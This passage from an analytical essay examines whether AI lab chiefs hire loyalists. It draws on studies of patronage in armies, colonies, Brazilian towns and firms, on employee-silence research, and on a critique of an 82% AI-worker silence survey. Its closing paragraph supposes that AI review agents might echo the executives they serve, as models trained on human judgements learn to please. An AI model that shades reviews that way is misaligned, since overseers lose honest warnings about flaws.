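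Either explanation could account for the number of signatures. Some employees no doubt admired Altman. Others had a financial reason to sign, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Some may have signed because everyone around them had. Sutskever believed Altman had lied, and signed for the company's sake rather than out of loyalty to him. A secret vote held before Microsoft made its offer would have been much more informative. If most employees had still threatened to resign with no jobs waiting for them, loyalty would be the better explanation.

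It's also unclear whether Altman came back more secure or less. He had learned that close colleagues would collect evidence against him, which in Egorov and Sonin's model would give him reason to choose more loyal ones. The directors had learned that dismissing him could make nearly all the staff leave, which should have made him safer and allowed him to hire independent people. The model therefore doesn't clearly predict whom he would appoint next.

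### Who controls five labs

The risk of removal varies among the leading labs. The table gives the formal position at each and what the public record contains about personal ties. The safety lead is whoever is mainly responsible for a lab's safety work.

| Lab and head | Who can remove the head | Who appoints the safety lead | Evidence of hiring or promotion by personal tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Sam Altman | The company's board, whose directors the nonprofit can dismiss | The chief executive appoints the chair and members of the Safety Advisory Group | Pachocki's promotion fits, but so does promotion on merit |
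| Anthropic: Dario Amodei | The board; an independent trust can dismiss directors, according to Lazzaro | Not publicly documented | Amodei founded the company with former colleagues, including his sister |
| Google DeepMind: Demis Hassabis | The leadership of its parent company, Alphabet | Not publicly documented | None showing that a tie decided a safety appointment |
| Meta's AI division: Alexandr Wang | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive | Not publicly documented | None showing that a tie decided a safety appointment |
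| xAI: Elon Musk | The board of SpaceX, its parent company, which Musk also heads | Not publicly documented | None showing that a tie decided a safety appointment |

Anthropic has the clearest personal ties. Seven former OpenAI leaders founded it, including Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, has also worked there. But Karnofsky had spent years directing charitable money to work on AI risk before he joined, so a chief executive with no personal ties to him might also have wanted to hire him. Founders who left OpenAI together over its direction may also be more willing than most employees to argue with one another. The ties alone can't show whether Anthropic hires for loyalty to its chief executive.

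There is no systematic evidence either way for the other labs. Labs don't publish who else they considered for a senior safety post or who made the final choice. The public can easily see when a lab appoints a former colleague, but not when it rejects an outsider for being too argumentative, so press reports show many personal ties and very little about whether those ties affected the choice.

Altman and Amodei are most like the ruler in Egorov and Sonin's model, since each runs a company whose board can dismiss him. Hassabis and Wang each have a superior who can replace them, so they are more like Friebel and Raith's manager. If either felt threatened, he would have the most reason to avoid hiring people who might impress those above him, meaning Alphabet's leaders for Hassabis and Zuckerberg for Wang. Zuckerberg and Musk are the most secure, because Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder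 votes and Musk heads both xAI and its parent. They have the least to gain from surrounding themselves with loyalists, but if they did so anyway, hardly anyone could overrule them.

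## What choosing for loyalty has done in governments and firms

AI labs keep their personnel files private, but many governments have opened theirs or left them in archives. Economists and political scientists have used these records to study whether leaders chose people with ties to them over more able candidates, and whether the work suffered. Few studies answer both questions, and an answer to one doesn't settle the other. A leader may give a less able friend a job that almost anyone could do, or give an important job to a very able friend who does it badly because nobody will punish him.

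### Whom autocrats promote

Between 1975 and 1983 an army unit called Intelligence Battalion 601 directed the surveillance, detention and disappearance of thousands of Argentines. The regime relied heavily on the battalion, yet it drew disproportionately on officers with poor grades. Scharpf and Gläßel's *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* compares the 152 military academy graduates who served there with the rest of the 4,287 officers who could have joined it. A typical infantry officer had a 9% chance of joining the battalion if he graduated at the bottom of his class and a 2.5% chance if he graduated at the top.

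Egorov and Sonin would expect a dictator to seek out such men for their loyalty. Scharpf and Gläßel looked at why the men wanted to join. The Argentine army retired officers who were repeatedly passed over for promotion, so those with bad grades needed a way to save their careers. Secret police work was gruesome enough to put off rivals with better prospects. Men who served in the battalion stayed in the army about 16 months longer than officers with similar records who did not, and they retired at higher ranks. If a job is so unpleasant that mainly people with poor prospects apply, a leader can therefore end up with a dependent staff without looking for one.

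Academy rank explains only a small part of who joined, since even a man at the bottom of his class had a 91% chance of serving elsewhere. Scharpf and Gläßel also did not measure how well the battalion performed, so they cannot say whether top-ranked cadets would have done the work differently. According to the University of Copenhagen (2026), Scharpf believes the same career logic operates in companies. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from an army that forced people out and offered them few other careers.

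China's leaders have promoted officers for both loyalty and skill. *How the Party Commands the Gun* (Mattingly, 2022) followed 674 senior Chinese officers between 1978 and 2019. Mattingly counted an officer as tied to a top leader if they had served in the same military region at the same time. About 21% of officers without a tie became full members of the Communist Party's Central Committee, a body of roughly 200 people that helps choose the country's rulers. A tie raised the chance by 19 percentage points, combat experience by 31 and college or academy training by 13. Experience still mattered more than ties after he adjusted for age, background and other differences.

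The balance seemed to depend on the kind of danger the leaders faced. Mattingly identified two party congresses that coincided with serious threats at home. One began in 1987, amid student protests and a split in the leadership, and the other in 2012, after the politician Bo Xilai had campaigned openly for power. In those periods 39% of the generals on the Central Committee had ties to a top leader, compared with 21% at other times. The main foreign threat was a confrontation with the United States over Taiwan in the 1990s. In that period 23% of the generals on the committee had fought in a war, compared with 6% at other times.

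The findings depend heavily on which years count as dangerous, because there are only two periods of domestic threat and one of foreign threat. *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"* (Jetter and Swasito, 2024) reproduced the main results from Mattingly's data, but the result for domestic threats changed in size and even in direction when such threats were defined in other ways. The result for foreign threats kept its direction more reliably. Mattingly's *Response to Jetter and Swasito (2024)* questioned the quality of the alternative data and whether they measured the right concept, and argued that identifying a threat takes knowledge of the country. He may well be right about the data, but a pattern that rests on one scholar's choice of two congresses is weak support for the claim that insecurity makes leaders favour loyalists. The evidence that ties help an officer's career in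 general is much better.

Ties can also count against people seeking the highest posts. *Networks of coercion* (Jost and Mattingly, 2025) maps the connections between China's civilian politicians and 34,140 military officers from 1927 to 2014. Civilians with strong military ties were more likely to reach the Central Committee but less likely to reach the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group that runs the country. The penalty was greatest for those outside the leader's circle. The pattern resembles the model by Gehlbach and his co-authors, in which a ruler values a middling deputy as a helper but keeps the deputy from becoming a rival.

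Autocrats also reward good results less consistently than elected leaders do. *There's No Gratitude (In Dictatorships)* (Willibald Schmid and Nyrup, 2023) examined more than 2,800 finance ministers and found that economic growth helped them keep their jobs in democracies but not in autocracies. Growth is a crude measure of a minister's skill, since it also depends on harvests, oil prices and luck, but that is true under both kinds of government. An autocracy's indifference to results need not be permanent, though. *Performance and Promotions in an Autocracy* (Aaskoven and Nyrup, 2021), which studied the careers of the Nazi Party's regional leaders, the Gauleiters, from 1936 to 1944, argued that how much a regime rewards economic performance depends on its goals at the time and on how well it can monitor its subordinates.

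### Jobs for supporters and friends

Brazil offers some of the best evidence on whom politicians hire, because its records cover every public employee. In *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations*, Colonnelli, Prem and Teso (2020) linked these records to about two million people who had run for local councils or given money to local campaigns. They focused on towns with very close mayoral races, where luck plays a large part in the result, so the winner's and runner-up's supporters should be much alike in other ways. After the election, about 22.5% of the runner-up's supporters held public jobs, and the share was 10.5 percentage points higher among the winner's supporters.

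Backing the winner helped less able supporters the most. Among people who had run for a council, it raised the chance of a public job by about 15 percentage points for those whose earlier private-sector earnings were in the lowest third and about 9.5 points for those in the top third. Mayors still gave ability some weight. For jobs that required a university degree, having the degree mattered far more than having backed the winner.

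Colonnelli and his co-authors found evidence suggesting that mayors gave supporters public jobs mainly to reward their help, and did not much mind what they believed. People who had recently switched to the winning party gained about as much as its long-standing supporters. Supporters gained only in the town where they had helped, even if the same party governed the town next door. They quickly lost their jobs when the party lost a later election.

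The study did not measure whether public services got worse. Colonnelli and colleagues cited Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, who found that pupils' test scores fell when a new party took over a Brazilian town and replaced education staff with less competent people. Some of that drop may have come from the staff turnover itself. The evidence on ability also has gaps, since only 27% of the council candidates and 39% of the donors had worked in the private sector before the election. Another team studied ordinary party members and found no significant drop in quality, so the problem may be worst among the people a mayor owes most.

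The British Empire provides direct evidence about results. The minister in charge of the colonies could appoint governors as he pleased until 1930, when a reform limited his choice through an independent board. In *The Costs of Patronage*, Xu (2018) combined personnel and financial records from 1854 to 1966 to study the effect of a governor's connections to the minister. He counted a governor as connected if he and the minister shared ancestors, both belonged to the aristocracy or had attended the same elite schools or universities.

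*The costs of public sector patronage*, Xu's summary published by Microeconomic Insights, reports that before the reform, connected governors earned 10% more than others because they got the larger and healthier colonies closer to London. They also raised 4% less tax revenue a year, mainly because they granted more exemptions to settler elites, and they invested less in public works. The salary and revenue gaps disappeared after 1930.

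Governors served fixed six-year terms while ministers in London came and went, so Xu could compare the same governor in the same colony with and without a friend in office. The governor's ability was the same in both periods, so it cannot explain the lost revenue. He probably feared the consequences of poor work less while his friend was minister. A leader who appoints a brilliant friend may still get poor work if the friend expects protection.

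Revenue is an imperfect measure of good government, particularly in a colony, where the people who paid had no say in how officials spent the money. But it is hard to argue that exemptions for rich settlers helped the population. The 1930 reform also coincided with the start of the Great Depression, which disrupted colonial finances. The Depression could explain the gap's disappearance only if it affected connected governors differently from other governors.

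### Why connected officers fought better

In the Royal Navy, promoting people with connections improved results. In *Patronage for Productivity*, Voth and Xu (2019) studied the careers of 5,848 British naval officers between 1690 and 1849, when personal connections often decided promotions. Some officers had family ties to either of the navy's two most senior leaders when they were promoted to post-captain, the rank that brought command of a large warship. They went on to capture and destroy more enemy ships than officers promoted to that rank without such ties.

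Voth and Xu examined 172 fights between single ships to test whether well-connected officers had done better only because they got better ships or easier missions. These ships often met by chance, so an officer's friends could not have picked his opponent. Connected officers still won markedly more often, mainly because fewer of their fights ended without a clear result. They seem to have been less willing to break off. Their advantage also lasted after the relative who had promoted them left office, whereas the behaviour of colonial governors changed when the minister did.

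Voth and Xu explain the result by what an admiral knows. He has watched a nephew grow up but may have only a few letters about a stranger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average candidate would score 50 as a captain and that two men both look like an 80. The admiral trusts his impression of his nephew enough to give it a weight of 0.8, and his impression of the stranger only enough for a weight of 0.4. He expects the nephew to score

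50 + 0.8 × 30 = 74

and the stranger to score

50 + 0.4 × 30 = 62.

He is right to promote his nephew. But if he also gets pleasure worth 15 points to him from promoting a relative, he will choose a cousin he expects to score 60 over a stranger he expects to score 70, and patronage will then do harm.

The records cover 4,193 promotions under 49 Admiralty boards, some of which were much more inclined than others to reward merit. Connected officers promoted by the merit-minded boards did especially well. The more a board favoured relatives simply for being relatives, the worse its connected officers performed. Boards paid more attention to merit and less to family during major wars, when a bad captain could do the most damage.

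Many officers without relatives at the top had patrons lower down, such as the captain they had first served under, so Voth and Xu were partly comparing one kind of patronage with another. They also have no figures from other navies, so they can't say whether patronage helped to make the British navy the most successful.

### Officials who disagree with the president

Evidence from the United States supports the claim that people work better for leaders whose aims they share. Most federal employees keep their jobs when a new president arrives, so many then work for a party they oppose. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, matched personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations, then examined contracts managed by more than 15,000 procurement officers, who buy services and construction work for the government.

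The study compared each officer's contracts under presidents of the officer's own party with those under presidents of the other party. Under the other party, costs overran by an extra 1% of the contract's original value, or about $100,000 on a $10 million contract. That made the average overrun about 6% larger. The effect was concentrated in large and uncertain contracts, where an officer's effort matters most. Complex contracts were also more likely to run late under the other party.

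Spenkuch and his co-authors found no sign that officers on the losing side had received harder contracts or worse career prospects. In surveys, federal employees reported working harder and identifying more with their organisation's mission when their own party held the White House. Low morale therefore probably explains the overruns, but the surveys cover employees in general and so don't prove it. Party registration is only a rough guide to what someone believes, and the personnel records leave out the Defense Department, the largest federal buyer.

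The finding fits Van den Steen's argument that orders can secure obedience but not enthusiasm. It does not show that presidents should choose procurement officers by party. The officers in the study were hired through a civil service that largely ignored politics, and Spenkuch and colleagues measured what happened when these officers disagreed with their leaders. A president who hired for agreement might gain the 1% but lose more by turning away good candidates from the other party. An AI lab that requires applicants to share its leader's opinions faces the same tradeoff.

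Doubters may also be better at looking for a plan's faults, but overruns measure only how well officers carry the plan out.

### Chief executives and their appointees

Research on companies is closer to the situation of someone running an AI lab. In *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud* (2015), Khanna, Kim and Lu found that companies were more likely to commit fraud, and the fraud was less likely to be detected, when the chief executive had appointed more of the top executives and directors. Connections through past jobs, schools or clubs had no significant effect. The result on appointments is consistent with what Landier and his co-authors found about executives appointed before the chief executive.

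Researchers can observe only detected frauds, so they need statistical assumptions to distinguish honest companies from those that hid their misconduct. But if the result is right, owing someone a job matters more than having known them for years. An observer of Anthropic would then learn less from the founders' shared past at OpenAI than from who has chosen the company's executives since.

Some owners value loyalty more than performance. In a survey of Italian managers, Bandiera, Guiso, Prat and Sadun found that firms that tied pay and promotion to results attracted more talented managers than firms, often family-owned, that gave more weight to the manager's relationship with the owner. Able people may avoid a firm where pleasing the owner is the way to get ahead, so favoring loyalty may affect who applies as well as whom the owner picks.

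Managers sometimes know things that formal tests miss. Voth and Xu noted that studies of private firms, including family firms, find benefits from letting managers use their own judgement much more often than studies of governments do. They cited as an exception Hoffman and colleagues (2017), who found that managers who overruled a hiring test hired workers who left sooner.

An experiment suggests that people choose subordinates mostly for ability when they have nothing to fear from them. Leal (2025), in *Hiring Intrinsically Motivated Agents*, asked students at a Canadian university to act as managers and analysed the choices of 78 of them. Each manager rated 20 workers from 0 to 100, knowing how many of ten sums each worker had solved in an earlier test and how many of ten tokens the worker had shared with a stranger.

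In one of the two jobs, the worker and the manager each earned 10 points for every sum the worker solved. For every sum the worker skipped, the worker got 15 points and the manager got nothing. A purely selfish worker would skip every sum, so a manager had good reason to look for generosity. But one more correct answer in the earlier test raised a worker's rating by nearly 5 points, while one more shared token raised it by just over 1.5. Students in science, engineering and health subjects gave ability even more weight.

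Managers disagreed most about a worker who had solved all ten sums and shared nothing. Twenty-one managers ranked this worker in their top three, and 22 ranked the worker in their bottom five. The managers who had shared the most tokens themselves valued an extra token 76% more than the others did. People who care about being trustworthy seem to look for the same quality in others, so a lab founded by people with a strong sense of mission might hire for it without planning to.

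In earlier experiments without contracts, people tended to prefer generous partners to productive ones. Leal suggested that a contract replaces some of the trust, since it pays the worker for results. He did not test this by removing the contract, and in this job the contract paid workers more for skipping than for working. The managers may have overvalued ability. Sharing tokens with a stranger also differs from loyalty to a boss, and none of these managers risked losing a job to a talented subordinate.

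### What separates the harmful cases from the helpful ones

The word "tie" covers very different relationships in these studies. The table sets out what each relationship involved and what followed.

| Setting | What the tie involved | Were the favoured people less able? | Did the work suffer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina's secret police | Service that could rescue a failing career | Yes, judging by academy grades | Unknown |
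| Brazilian towns | A job in return for political support | Yes, on most measures | Probably, judging by related research on schools |
| British colonies before 1930 | A friend in London who could offer protection | Unknown | Yes, revenue was 4% lower |
| Royal Navy | A relative who knew the officer well | No | No, connected officers fought better |
| US procurement | Support for the president's party | Does not apply, since party did not decide who got the job | No, officers did better work under their own party |

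A bad choice hurt some of these leaders much more than others. An admiral who promoted a timid nephew in wartime might lose a battle and his reputation. A mayor who gave a donor a clerk's job lost very little, and the donor's money had helped to elect him. The same admirals paid less attention to merit in peacetime, so character alone does not explain why they chose differently from the mayors.

Poor work continues unless someone both notices it and wants to stop it. Ministers in London knew how much revenue each colony raised, but a minister had little reason to object when revenue fell in a colony his friend governed. The reform of 1930 helped by giving an independent board a say in who became a governor.

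Minimum standards also limit the damage. A young man with powerful relatives still had to serve six years at sea and satisfy a panel of captains before he could become a lieutenant, so the admirals were choosing among people who could all sail a warship. In Brazil, backing the winner helped most with jobs that required no competitive examination. A chief executive's freedom to choose a head of testing is less worrying if every candidate has already shown they can find dangerous faults.

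The source of the tie also matters. A leader who has worked with someone for years may know how that person behaves under pressure, which is useful even if the person is no more loyal than anyone else. Someone whose career the leader rescued owes the leader a favor. Many working relationships involve both familiarity and obligation, and the main basis of a long friendship can change from one to the other.

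### How far this applies to research staff

Economists have argued that a leader's personal judgement is most useful when performance is hard to measure, because formal qualifications are then least informative. Performance is hard to measure in research, and particularly in safety research. If a tester reports no serious problems, the model may be safe or the tester may be bad at the job. A chief executive who has worked with the tester for five years is better placed than a hiring committee to judge which is true.

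The same uncertainty makes favouritism easy to hide. The evidence closest to an AI lab's research staff is a 2018 study of the Chinese Academy of Sciences by Fisman and colleagues, which Voth and Xu cited. Scholars who shared a home town with members of the admissions committee had less distinguished records than others. Committee members may have known of strengths that the records left out, as the admirals did, but favouritism is the more likely explanation, because you learn much less about someone's science by sharing a home town with them than you learn about a nephew's courage by growing up with him.

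Competition between labs should push their leaders to hire able engineers, much as foreign threats seem to have pushed China's leaders towards experienced generals. If a lab head hires a weak engineer to train the next model, the model will perform poorly, customers will leave and the mistake will be obvious within months. Competition gives leaders much less reason to hire able critics. If a tester misses a serious danger, the harm may not appear for years and may fall mostly on people outside the company, whereas a good tester can delay a launch immediately. A lab could therefore choose its engineers strictly on merit while taking little care over who checks its models.

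The head of a lab may also face a hostile board and strong competitors at the same time. Mattingly's theory makes no prediction for leaders who face both domestic and foreign threats, because whether they choose loyalty or skill depends on which threat they consider more dangerous. A chief executive might hire the best engineers and keep a loyal friend in charge of whatever the board sees.

The Argentine findings should apply less to AI labs, because most researchers can find other work. They would apply more if a lab gave safety testing low status and few promotions. Ambitious people would avoid the work, and those who stayed would depend more on the goodwill of whoever gave them the job.

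A lab can make some of this work easier to measure by planting known faults in a practice model, asking testers to find them, and comparing the results of people the chief executive brought in with everyone else's. Neither group could choose easy faults, just as captains who met by chance at sea could not choose easy opponents. The test would measure how well people find faults, but not whether they would report one that the chief executive did not want to hear about.

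## Whether subordinates hold back objections from leaders they depend on

A tester who finds a serious fault still has to tell someone who may not want to hear about it. Records of appointments and promotions rarely show what people kept to themselves, so psychologists and management researchers have surveyed employees or observed people in experiments. Their work shows convincingly that silence is common, but less clearly how much of it comes from depending on a particular leader.

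### What employees keep from their bosses

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes, who worked in consulting, finance, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four of them (85%) recalled at least one time when they had felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with their bosses. Only 51% said they were generally comfortable speaking up at work, while 23% said they definitely were not. The rest could speak up only to certain people or about certain subjects.

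Respondents most often felt unable to discuss the poor performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%), and 35% felt unable to raise problems with how the organisation worked. One man at a non-profit said he and his colleagues generally didn't tell project directors about holes in the research process. A safety objection often involves both subjects, because reporting that a safeguard has failed implies that whoever built or approved it made a mistake.

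According to a Harvard Business Review excerpt in NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence*, interviewees most often stayed silent because they feared being seen in a bad light, for example as complainers, and damaging valued relationships. The third most common reason was the belief that speaking up would make no difference. A promise not to fire people who object would do little about either reason.

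These employees had good prospects. They were studying for a business degree in a large city, and 70% had already worked for another organisation. Their silence counts against the argument that scarce staff speak freely because they can leave. A rival's job offer protects a researcher's income, but her colleagues could still think her a nuisance while she stays.

The 85% figure may come from an unrepresentative sample. Milliken and her co-authors told the students that the study was about when people speak to their superiors, so those with relevant experiences may have been more willing to volunteer. The figure also counts anyone who had kept quiet even once, in jobs that had lasted four years on average, so it doesn't measure the share of problems that go unreported.

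Milliken and colleagues cite older studies which found that subordinates filter bad news most when they badly want promotion and when they distrust their supervisor, although the evidence is inconsistent. Leader-centric hiring could therefore have opposing effects on candor. Someone the chief executive chose probably trusts her more than a stranger would, which should make him franker, but more of his career depends on her good opinion, which should make him more careful.

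### Rules that people rarely test

Employees may keep quiet even without any threat from their current boss. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) examined beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted. They first interviewed employees at a large corporation, who were reluctant to offer even suggestions meant to help the company, and then surveyed people elsewhere to see how widely they held the same beliefs. They also developed questionnaires to measure five of the beliefs, and the answers helped predict silence beyond what other explanations could account for.

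The blog post *Implicit voice theories* (2012) lists the five. The table applies each to the invented tester who gets a few dangerous answers from a model a week before its release.

| Belief | How it could stop the tester |
|---|---|
| The boss identifies with the current plan, so criticising it means criticising the boss | Her manager proposed the release date |
| You need solid data or a solution before you speak | She doesn't know yet whether the safeguard or the test is broken |
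| You should not go over your boss's head | Her manager says he will deal with it |
| You should not embarrass your boss in front of others | The last meeting before the release includes her manager's superiors |
| Speaking up harms your career | She is hoping for a promotion next month |

The belief that an objection needs solid data could be especially harmful in safety work, because a tester who waits until she is sure may not speak up until after the release.

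People who follow such rules may stay silent without feeling afraid. Detert and Edmondson wrote that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place", as quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*. A lab that asked its staff whether they feared retaliation could therefore get reassuring answers from people who would never contradict a manager in a meeting. A new chief executive who sincerely wants criticism could also inherit staff who learned these rules under someone else.

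Surveys can't fully establish that the beliefs cause the silence. An employee who has kept quiet about something important might adopt the belief afterwards, because it makes the silence look sensible.

Feeling powerless has a similar effect. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran one laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one of employees in many industries. They found that feeling they have little power is a key reason people stay silent, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*. IEDP's *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?* reports that the effect was much weaker among employees who considered their supervisor open to input.

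This is encouraging for a chief executive who has hired people with few other prospects, because their dependence on her may do less harm if they believe she wants to hear bad news. But they have to believe this before they bring her any, and their best evidence is how she has reacted in the past.

### How managers treat people who challenge them

In *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, James Detert and Ethan Burris (2007) studied 3,149 employees and 223 managers at a restaurant chain. Employees spoke up more when they thought their manager was open to suggestions. Openness was more consistently linked to speaking up than inspirational leadership was, apparently because it made people feel safe speaking up. The link was strongest among the best performers. If that also holds in AI labs, a manager who dislikes criticism may discourage objections most among the testers with the best judgement.

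Detert and Burris accounted for differences in personality and job satisfaction, but their evidence still came from questionnaires. Managers may become more open when their staff bring them good ideas, in which case the employees' behaviour would explain the managers' openness.

In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012), Burris used a field study and two experiments to examine how managers respond to employees' suggestions. He distinguished challenging suggestions, meant to change how things are done, from supportive ones, meant to preserve existing practices. Managers rated employees who challenged them as worse performers and were less willing to back their ideas. They also saw these employees as less loyal and more threatening, which helped explain the poor ratings.

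The experiments matter because, in an ordinary workplace, the people who complain most might be worse at their jobs. An experimenter can keep the employee the same and change only the message, so the penalty has to come from the challenge.

A lab can lose its critics this way without anyone intending it. If managers mark people down for challenging them, a chief executive who promotes strictly on performance ratings will gradually promote people who don't, even if she believes she is rewarding merit. Burris's results also suggest that managers judge loyalty partly by whether someone agrees with them, so an employee devoted to the lab's mission could get a reputation for disloyalty by defending it.

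*Managing to Stay in the Dark* (2014), by Nathanael Fast, Burris and Caroline Bartel, reports a field study in which managers who doubted their ability to do the job asked for less input, and their employees offered less. In a follow-up experiment, participants who were made to feel incompetent in a managerial role sought fewer opinions, thought less of an employee who spoke up, and were less inclined to act on what the employee said. The researchers traced these reactions to a need to protect the ego.

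A manager can feel incompetent even when her post is secure. Egorov and Sonin's ruler is perfectly rational and wants every warning she can get, whereas the managers in this experiment preferred not to hear any. A chief executive could have complete control of her board and still avoid questions about a technology she no longer feels she understands. In an AI lab, feeling incompetent may be a more common danger than fearing a coup, because the technology changes so quickly that many senior people must sometimes feel they don't understand it.

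The experiments show that a challenge can lower a manager's opinion of the person who makes it, and that self-doubt can make managers avoid advice. The surveys suggest that these reactions occur in real workplaces and that employees adjust to them. But participants in an experiment don't live with the consequences of ignoring a warning, and restaurant staff seldom have to report a public danger. The studies also don't compare people a leader brought in with people the leader inherited, which would be the most direct test of leader-centric hiring.

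A leader also can't judge how much her staff are holding back by how often they speak up. Morrison's 2023 review, *Employee Voice and Silence*, treats speaking up and staying silent as separate behaviours, not as opposite ends of a single scale. A researcher may criticise the design of a test every week and never mention that she thinks the lab should not release the model.

### The survey behind the 82% figure

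A survey by Movchan Agency, published on its company blog in October 2026, appeared to show that this problem was nearly universal in AI. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 82% of AI workers had stayed silent about safety concerns.

The question was broader than the headline. Respondents said whether they had ever stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. An engineer who let a colleague exaggerate a chatbot's accuracy for that reason would count, even if nobody could have been harmed. Someone who had kept quiet only once in a long career would also count, although 54% said it had happened more than once.

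A high figure is almost inevitable when people have many chances to keep quiet. If someone has n concerns and stays silent about each with probability s, the chance of at least one silence is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

With ten concerns, this reaches 82% when s is 16%. With three, s would have to be 44%. The survey result could therefore come from a workforce that withholds about a sixth of its concerns or from one that withholds nearly half. Two decades earlier, Milliken and her colleagues got 85% when they asked business students about any important issue at work. On this evidence, AI workers may be no more likely to stay silent than other workers.

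The figure also depends on whom the agency asked. "AI workers" could include people who fit chatbots to an insurer's website, who know little about how OpenAI or Anthropic treats a failed weapons test. Unless the agency drew its respondents at random from a list of lab employees, which few outsiders could obtain, the figure describes only the people who chose to answer, and staff who feel strongly about safety are probably more likely to answer. Of those surveyed, 72% said they would personally support a memorandum to pause AI capability. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a different survey of AI researchers, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but an unusually worried group of respondents would produce a gap in that direction.

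Such numbers can vary widely with the wording of the question. Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses, asked employees who use AI whether they felt safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reported that three in ten said no because they feared retaliation. That is far below 82%, but Writer asked whether employees felt safe reporting, not whether they had ever kept quiet.

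The 82% figure is therefore weak evidence about how often lab staff withhold safety objections, but the reasons people gave for staying silent are more interesting. Of those asked, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity. A rival lab can compensate a researcher for lost equity, and labs competing for staff often do something similar. But a researcher who expects every lab to shun her doesn't have the prospect of another job that is supposed to make her willing to object. Labs have readily hired one another's critics, so her fear may be exaggerated, but it would still keep her quiet.

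AIWI, a nonprofit that works for stronger protections for AI employees, runs its own survey, developed with Coventry University. The university's ethics board approved the questions, and AIWI stores contact details separately from answers. Both measures should help people answer frankly, but neither prevents bias in who chooses to take part. AIWI also has a cause to promote.

A more useful survey would ask each person about the last safety concern they had, whether they raised it, with whom, and what happened next. The answers would show what share of these concerns went unraised, which is needed to work out how often objections reach leaders.

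### Ten reviewers and one flaw

Small changes in how readily each person speaks can have large effects on a group. In an invented example, ten reviewers examine a model that has a dangerous flaw. Each notices the flaw with probability a, and anyone who notices it speaks with probability b. If the reviewers act independently, the chance that at least one objects is

1 − (1 − ab)¹⁰.

Any objection then has to pass two managers in turn, each of whom passes it on half the time.

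| Chance of noticing (a) | Chance of speaking (b) | At least one reviewer objects | An objection passes both managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 26% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 18% | 5% |

In the first row, each of the ten reviewers has only a 15% chance of noticing the flaw and mentioning it, yet the group raises it four times out of five, so a lab can tolerate some timidity. In the second row, the reviewers are just as likely to notice the flaw, but those who do mention it only one time in ten. The lab would now need about 53 reviewers to do as well as the original ten. In the third row, the reviewers are also less competent, as they might be if the leader had chosen them for loyalty over skill.

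Only the product of a and b matters in the formula, so halving the reviewers' skill does as much damage as halving their willingness to speak. But the two failures would look very different to an investigator afterwards, because in the second row there is a 97% chance that at least one reviewer noticed the flaw. Morrison and Milliken's *Sounds of Silence* describes a chief executive who wears no clothes while employees discuss it only in whispers behind closed doors. A lab in the second row is usually in that position, with at least one reviewer aware of a flaw that the leader doesn't know about.

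A leader also learns less from silence when people rarely speak. Suppose that half of all models have such a flaw and that reviewers never object to a sound one. The chance that a model is flawed falls from 50% to 16% if the first group of reviewers says nothing, but only to 42% if the second group says nothing. A chief executive who is equally reassured by silence from either group is making a serious mistake, and she may not know which group she has.

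The last column assumes that the managers treat the reviewers' objections as a single message, which they either pass on or stop. If they judged each objection separately, the chance in the first row would be 32% instead of 20%, because several reviewers may object and only one objection has to get through. The chance would barely change in the other rows, where more than one objection is rare. Managers who want to please the chief executive are also likely to stop every objection to a release for that reason.

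### When reviewers share opinions

In the calculation, each of the ten reviewers has an independent chance of noticing a flaw. But colleagues read the same papers, learn from the same failures and talk to each other. If the leader has hired people who think as she does, the reviewers will tend to notice and miss the same flaws.

Suppose that all ten reviewers are blind to the same half of all flaws, and that each notices 60% of the other half. Each still notices 30% of flaws overall and speaks up about half of those, but the chance that someone objects to a given flaw falls from 80% to 49%. Hiring ten more reviewers with the same blind spot raises it only to 50%, whereas ten more independent reviewers would have raised it from 80% to 96%. In the most extreme case, where all ten reviewers always notice exactly the same flaws, someone objects just 30% of the time.

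A shared view of the risks of speaking is equally harmful. Suppose everyone who notices a flaw mentions it when the mood in the room seems favourable, which is half the time, and nobody does otherwise. Each reviewer speaks as often as before, on average, but the chance of an objection again drops to 49%.

There is good reason to expect colleagues to develop a shared sense of whether it is safe to object. Morrison and Milliken argued that employees learn what they can safely say by watching and talking to one another, and Milliken and her colleagues later drew on that work. *A Multi‐Level Approach to Direct and Indirect Relationships between Organizational Voice Climate* proposes a model of how taken-for-granted beliefs about speaking up come to be shared across teams and organisations. If a manager humiliates one tester in a meeting, others will adjust what they say next time. The same process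 can make people more willing to speak up, because those who had kept quiet may support a colleague once she has spoken. Their support makes an objection harder to ignore, but it doesn't help if everyone is waiting for somebody else to start.

A lab that wants ten reviewers to be more useful than two or three therefore has to make some of them more independent of each other. It could ask each reviewer for a written judgement before any discussion, recruit people from different fields, or have some report to a different manager. These measures work even if the chief executive chose every reviewer, but less well if she chose them all for holding the same opinions.

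### AI reviewers and the executives they report to

As labs give more review work to AI agents, some of the human reasons for silence no longer apply, because an agent has no shares or friendships to protect. But it might still favour whoever it works for. Prendergast's yes-men learned to echo a supervisor because the supervisor judged their work, and developers similarly often train AI models on people's judgements of their answers.

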